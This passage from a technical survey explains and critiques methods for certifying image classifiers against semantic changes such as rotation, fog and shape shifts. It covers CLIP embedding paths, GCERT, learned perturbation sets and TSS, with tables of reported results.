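*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) also adds noise to features, but it proves that a radius certified for the features also holds for the pixels. This works because the first part of its network uses orthogonal convolutions and, like LipSim, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certificates are slightly worse than those from adding noise to pixels, but are much faster to compute. However, the first part of the network must be built from distance-preserving layers, so CLIP and DreamSim can't be used as they are.

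## Certificates along semantic directions

The certificates described so far cover every change up to a given size, in pixels or in features. A user may care more about one specific change, such as fog over a road or a dumpling that is more triangular than usual. A certificate for such a change follows a path from the original image towards the changed one and proves where along that path the label stays the same. The proof needs a mathematical description of the change, which researchers have taken from captions, image generators and explicit formulas.

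### A path through CLIP's embedding space

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers built from CLIP, which maps images and captions to unit vectors in the same space. Each class $c$ has a caption, such as "a photo of a gyoza", with vector $u_c$. The classifier assigns an image with vector $z$ to the class with the largest inner product $\langle z,u_c\rangle$.

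Two captions describe the change. To make the gyoza more triangular, Yang and colleagues use "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The vectors of these captions span a plane. The method splits $z$ into a part in that plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to it. It then rotates the part in the plane and keeps the remainder fixed:

$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\; e_1+\sin\varphi\; e_2)+z_\perp .$$

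Here $e_1$ is the original caption's vector and $e_2$ is the perpendicular direction in the plane. The path starts at the angle where $\gamma(\varphi)=z$ and ends at the second caption's angle or, if the user has a photograph with the target property, at that photograph's angle in the plane.

Treating this rotation as a real change in shape assumes that the inner product with a caption's vector measures how strongly an image has the described property, and that $z_\perp$ contains everything else about the image.

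Once the path is fixed, the certificate is exact. The gap between the scores of two classes along the path is

$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are numbers computed from the vectors. In a full turn this curve crosses zero at most twice, and a formula gives the crossings. The method finds them for every pair of classes, sorts them and reads off the label in each interval between them.

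Suppose the gap between "gyoza" and "samosa" has $A=0.02$, $B=-0.05$ and $C=0.01$, and the path runs from 10 to 40 degrees. The gap reaches zero at 32.5 degrees, so the label is "gyoza" for the first three quarters of the path, unless another class overtakes it earlier.

In Yang and colleagues' example, the label changes from "gyoza" to "samosa" 77% of the way along the path towards "triangular", and from "gyoza" to "dumplings" 63% of the way towards "soft". It never changes on the path towards "on a plate". When they made a samosa rounder, its label changed to "gyoza".

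The switch to "samosa" isn't necessarily an error, since a sufficiently triangular gyoza may look like one. To show what the end of the path might look like, Yang and colleagues retrieved the photographs closest to it. These were samosas with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, so even the nearest was about 0.4 away in Euclidean distance. By comparison, rotating a component of length 0.3 by 30 degrees moves a vector by only 0.16.

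### Whether real images follow the path

Yang and colleagues tested the path against sequences of images in which one property changes gradually. They generated some sequences with multimodal language models and assembled others from real photographs in eight datasets. They then fitted an arc to the CLIP vectors of each sequence and calculated the share of the arc on which the original label holds. The error is the difference between this share and the corresponding share of the certified path.

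They compared their method with ExactLine, an existing method that certifies all pixel-by-pixel blends of two images. The table shows some of the average errors, in percentage points.

| Images and change | ExactLine | Path to a caption | Path to a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated flowers, shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Real cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
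| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Real objects (Caltech101), style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

The new paths usually fit better than pixel blends, but less consistently than Yang and colleagues claim. The path to a caption did worse than ExactLine for aircraft backgrounds, the style of Caltech101 objects and the colour of generated food. Several other comparisons have zero error, which Yang and colleagues note can happen when the label never changes along the reference arc, in which case we learn little about where the path crosses a boundary.

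The test is weak evidence that a real image with the change lies on the path. The arc is a fitted model, and the photographs may lie some distance from it. CLIP, the model under test, also helped to order the real photographs. The path to a photograph has a further advantage because its end point comes from the last image of the same sequence. Yang and colleagues also compared the vectors directly and found their paths closer to the arcs than ExactLine's, but an average similarity can't show that a particular photograph is covered.

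### Allowing for distance from the path

Yang and colleagues therefore also give a certificate for vectors near the path. If the true vector may be up to $\delta$ away from $\gamma(\varphi)$, the label $y$ still holds when

$$\frac{m_{y,c}(\varphi)}{\|u_y-u_c\|_2}>\delta\quad\text{for every other class } c .$$

The left side is the distance from $\gamma(\varphi)$ to the flat boundary between the two classes, so the condition is a feature-space certificate of radius $\delta$ at each point of the path.

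This distance can't exceed 1, because $\gamma(\varphi)$ has length one and the boundary passes through the origin, so an allowance of 1 or more rules out any certificate. Yang and colleagues define $\delta$ as a limit on the distance between any image and its matching caption, and two unit vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5 are more than 1 apart. CLIP's image and caption vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the space (the "modality gap"), so the true $\delta$ may well be too large for any certificate.

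They tried a range of values of $\delta$ for CLIP rather than estimating it, and drew random vectors within $\delta$ of the path. The label rarely changed, even where the certificate no longer held, so they conclude that the bound is conservative. But random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions seldom point towards the boundary. Because the boundary is flat, a vector only slightly farther away than the certified distance can change the label.

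The same allowance could cover a small pixel perturbation. If the perturbation moves $z$ by a distance $s$, the new path is at most $s$ from the old one at every angle, because $r$ and $z_\perp$ each change by no more than the corresponding part of the movement. The label holds wherever the old path is more than $s$ from the boundary. The perturbation can also shift the starting angle, so the user has to check a wider range of angles.

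Ordinary CLIP has no useful proven limit on $s$. The attack on DreamSim, which contains a CLIP encoder, moved the features farther on average than any workable allowance. Smoothing the encoder with noise would provide a proven limit. Yang and colleagues did not test pixel perturbations, and they warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.

### Directions in a generator's latent space

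GCERT, the method that Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) present in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, starts from a generator instead of an encoder. A generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a list of numbers, into an image. To change a photograph, GCERT finds a code that reproduces it and moves the code in a direction $\hat s$:

$$x'=G(z+t\,\hat s),\qquad 0\le t\le t_{\max}.$$

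It then certifies the classifier $f$ on all these images by treating $f(G(\cdot))$ as one network whose input moves along a straight segment.

Every point on this path corresponds to an image, whereas a path in CLIP's space may contain vectors that no image produces. The proof also covers the whole classifier, including any sensitivity to the generated pixels. However, the certificate covers only images that the generator can produce. A tiny adversarial perturbation will usually take a photograph outside that set, because the latent code has far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. An encoder, by contrast, gives every perturbed photograph a vector, so we can at least measure that vector's distance from the certified path.

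The proof can be exact if both networks are piecewise linear. Each layer then turns a straight segment into a chain of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The class scores change linearly along each piece, so simple algebra gives the points where the label changes. For a fixed number of layers, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the width of the network, whereas exact methods for whole regions of inputs require an exponential amount.

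Yuan and colleagues require independence and continuity so that the segment can be described as, say, "all rotations up to 30 degrees". Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one property. A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by about $J\Delta z$, where $J$ is the generator's matrix of partial derivatives. GCERT separates $J^\top J$ into a low-rank part and noise, and uses the singular vectors of the low-rank part as directions. For a local change, such as closing a person's eyes, it projects a direction that changes the eyes onto the directions that leave the rest of the image unchanged.

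These directions are at right angles, so moving along one causes no movement along the others. But a single direction could still change properties that people see as separate, such as age and hair colour, if they vary together in the training images.

Continuity means that the image changes steadily with the code:

$$\frac1C\|z-z'\|_2\ \le\ d\bigl(G(z),G(z')\bigr)\ \le\ C\,\|z-z'\|_2 ,$$

where $d$ measures how much the content of the two images differs. The upper limit rules out sudden jumps and the lower limit rules out different codes for the same image. To encourage continuity, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with a penalty on random pairs of codes $z_0$ and $z_1$:

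$$\bigl\|\lambda G(z_1)+(1-\lambda)G(z_0)-G\bigl(z_0+\lambda(z_1-z_0)\bigr)\bigr\| .$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $(1-\lambda)$, which would penalise even a perfect generator at $\lambda=0$.)

A generator that reduced this penalty to zero would produce only pixel blends. Its image halfway between an upright digit and one rotated by 30 degrees would be a double exposure instead of a digit rotated by 15 degrees. The ordinary training loss, which rewards realistic images, discourages such blends. Training reduces the penalty only at sampled codes, so violations can remain between them, although Yuan and colleagues state that the penalty guarantees continuity.

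The proof about $f(G(\cdot))$ stays valid if independence or continuity fails, but the segment may then omit images with the named change or include others.

### What GCERT certified

Yuan and colleagues calculated how far they could rotate an MNIST digit before the classifier changed its label. The average was 41.1 degrees for a network of three fully connected layers and 72.3 degrees for a six-layer network that was mostly convolutional. Training the larger network on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits raised its average to 90.0 degrees. Each certificate took less than four seconds to compute.

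They also certified a network that classifies whether two photographs show the same person. The network's answer stayed the same on between 60.3% and 69.7% of images with changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses, and on at least 97.6% of images with changes in the orientation of the face.

For a network that steers a car, they added fog or rain to 500 dashcam images. They certified that the steering decision would not change for 96.2% of images in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog, and for 97.5% in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain. They used a faster, inexact proof technique, so the network may also be robust on some of the images they could not certify.

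Yuan and colleagues compared GCERT with DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value using the formula for rotation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was 0.075 with GCERT and 0.120 with DeepG. Yuan and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as greater precision, but a generator that missed some rotations would also produce a smaller gap. In their checks, the rectangle around the digit changed as expected in all 10,000 sampled cases, though the strokes inside it could still have been wrong.

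GCERT can't certify changes that were absent from the generator's training data, although Yuan and colleagues found that a few dozen images are enough to add a new change. The certified segment also may not contain the original photograph, because many generators can reproduce a given photograph only approximately and the segment starts at the reproduction.

### Measuring what a generator misses

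Reconstruction error is measurable, as Wong and Kolter (2020) show in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. Their generator $g$ takes both the original image $x$ and a latent code, and outputs a changed version of $x$. They train it on pairs of images, such as a scene under two kinds of lighting. The learned perturbation set contains every image that the generator makes from a ball of codes:

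$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

For a real changed image $\tilde x$ from the test set, they search the ball for the code that reproduces it best. The remaining error is

$$\min_{\|z\|_2\le\epsilon}d\bigl(g(z,x),\tilde x\bigr).$$

They also prove that good training limits this error. The core of the argument is that if the average squared error over random codes is 0.1 and the ball contains half of those codes, some code in the ball has a squared error of at most 0.2. Otherwise that half alone would push the average above 0.1.

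The average error on test images was 0.005 for twelve kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, including blur and fog, and 0.006 for 1,000 scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Wong and Kolter mention mean squared error as a possible distance. If they used it here, on pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 3.9 on a CIFAR-10 image.

That distance matters because a certificate for generated images can extend to nearby real ones. If the classifier also has a certified pixel radius $R$ at every image in $S(x)$, any real image less than $R$ from the set gets the same label. The Lipschitz classifiers described earlier certified about half of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42, so their certificates could not cover a real image 3.9 from the set.

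The set can also contain unwanted images even when the error is low, because a generator that could produce any image would have an error of zero. Wong and Kolter therefore also measure the average distance from randomly generated changes to the real one, which was 0.029 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. This average limits how much typical samples differ from the real change, but not how much the worst ones do.

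Wong and Kolter used the learned sets to attack classifiers, searching a ball of latent codes large enough to cover half of the encoded corruptions. A network trained on these attacks reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on corrupted images and 17.8% for one trained normally. Wong and Kolter also certified classifiers by applying randomized smoothing to the latent code.

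### Transformations with a formula

Simple changes, such as rotation or brightness, don't require a learned model. *TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) certifies a classifier for every value of a transformation's parameter within a given range. It applies randomized smoothing to the parameter, so the classifier votes over many randomly blurred or brightened copies of the image.

This works directly when applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter. Gaussian blur has this property, and the squared radii of the two blurs simply add up. Because an attacker can only add blur, noise that is never negative gives a better certificate. If the random amounts of blur follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$ and the top label has probability $p_A$, the label holds for any additional blur below

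$$\mu\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)} .$$

With $p_A=0.9$, this is $1.61\mu$, while Gaussian noise of the same variance gives $1.28\mu$.

Rotations don't compose exactly, because the rotated pixels don't line up with the grid and the software has to interpolate between them. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles from the range they want to certify and use ordinary randomized smoothing to certify an l2 radius around each rotated image. They also bound the l2 distance from any rotation in the range to its nearest sampled one. If this bound is smaller than every certified radius, the label holds for the whole range.

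This step failed for the learned sets, but it works here because the formula allows the angles to be sampled as finely as necessary. On CIFAR-10, calculating the distances for 556 angles took less than two seconds per image.

The table gives results on 500 ImageNet photographs as percentages. The last column shows an undefended network's accuracy under attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 74.4%.

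| Change | Certified accuracy | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| The same, plus a pixel change of l2 size 0.05 | 26.6 | 14.0 |

The certificate in the last row covers a named change and an arbitrary small pixel change together. Adding the pixel change lowered the score by only 0.2 points, but a size of 0.05 is only enough to change about 160 values by one brightness level each.

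The four approaches rely on different assumptions about the change:

| Approach | Avoids | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Path in CLIP's space | Training images for each change | Moving between captions matches the effect of the real change |
| GCERT | Path points that no image produces | The generator reproduces the photograph and every degree of the change |
| Learned perturbation sets | Reducing the change to one direction | The training pairs represent the changes that users will meet |
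| TSS | A learned model of the change | The real change follows the formula |

TSS makes the strongest claim about real images, but only for changes that a formula can describe. Brightening every pixel by the same amount has a formula, while moving a lamp across a room changes shadows and reflections in ways that depend on the objects in the room. Li and colleagues' models were also more accurate than undefended ones on corruptions such as snow and frost, but none of their certificates covered those changes.
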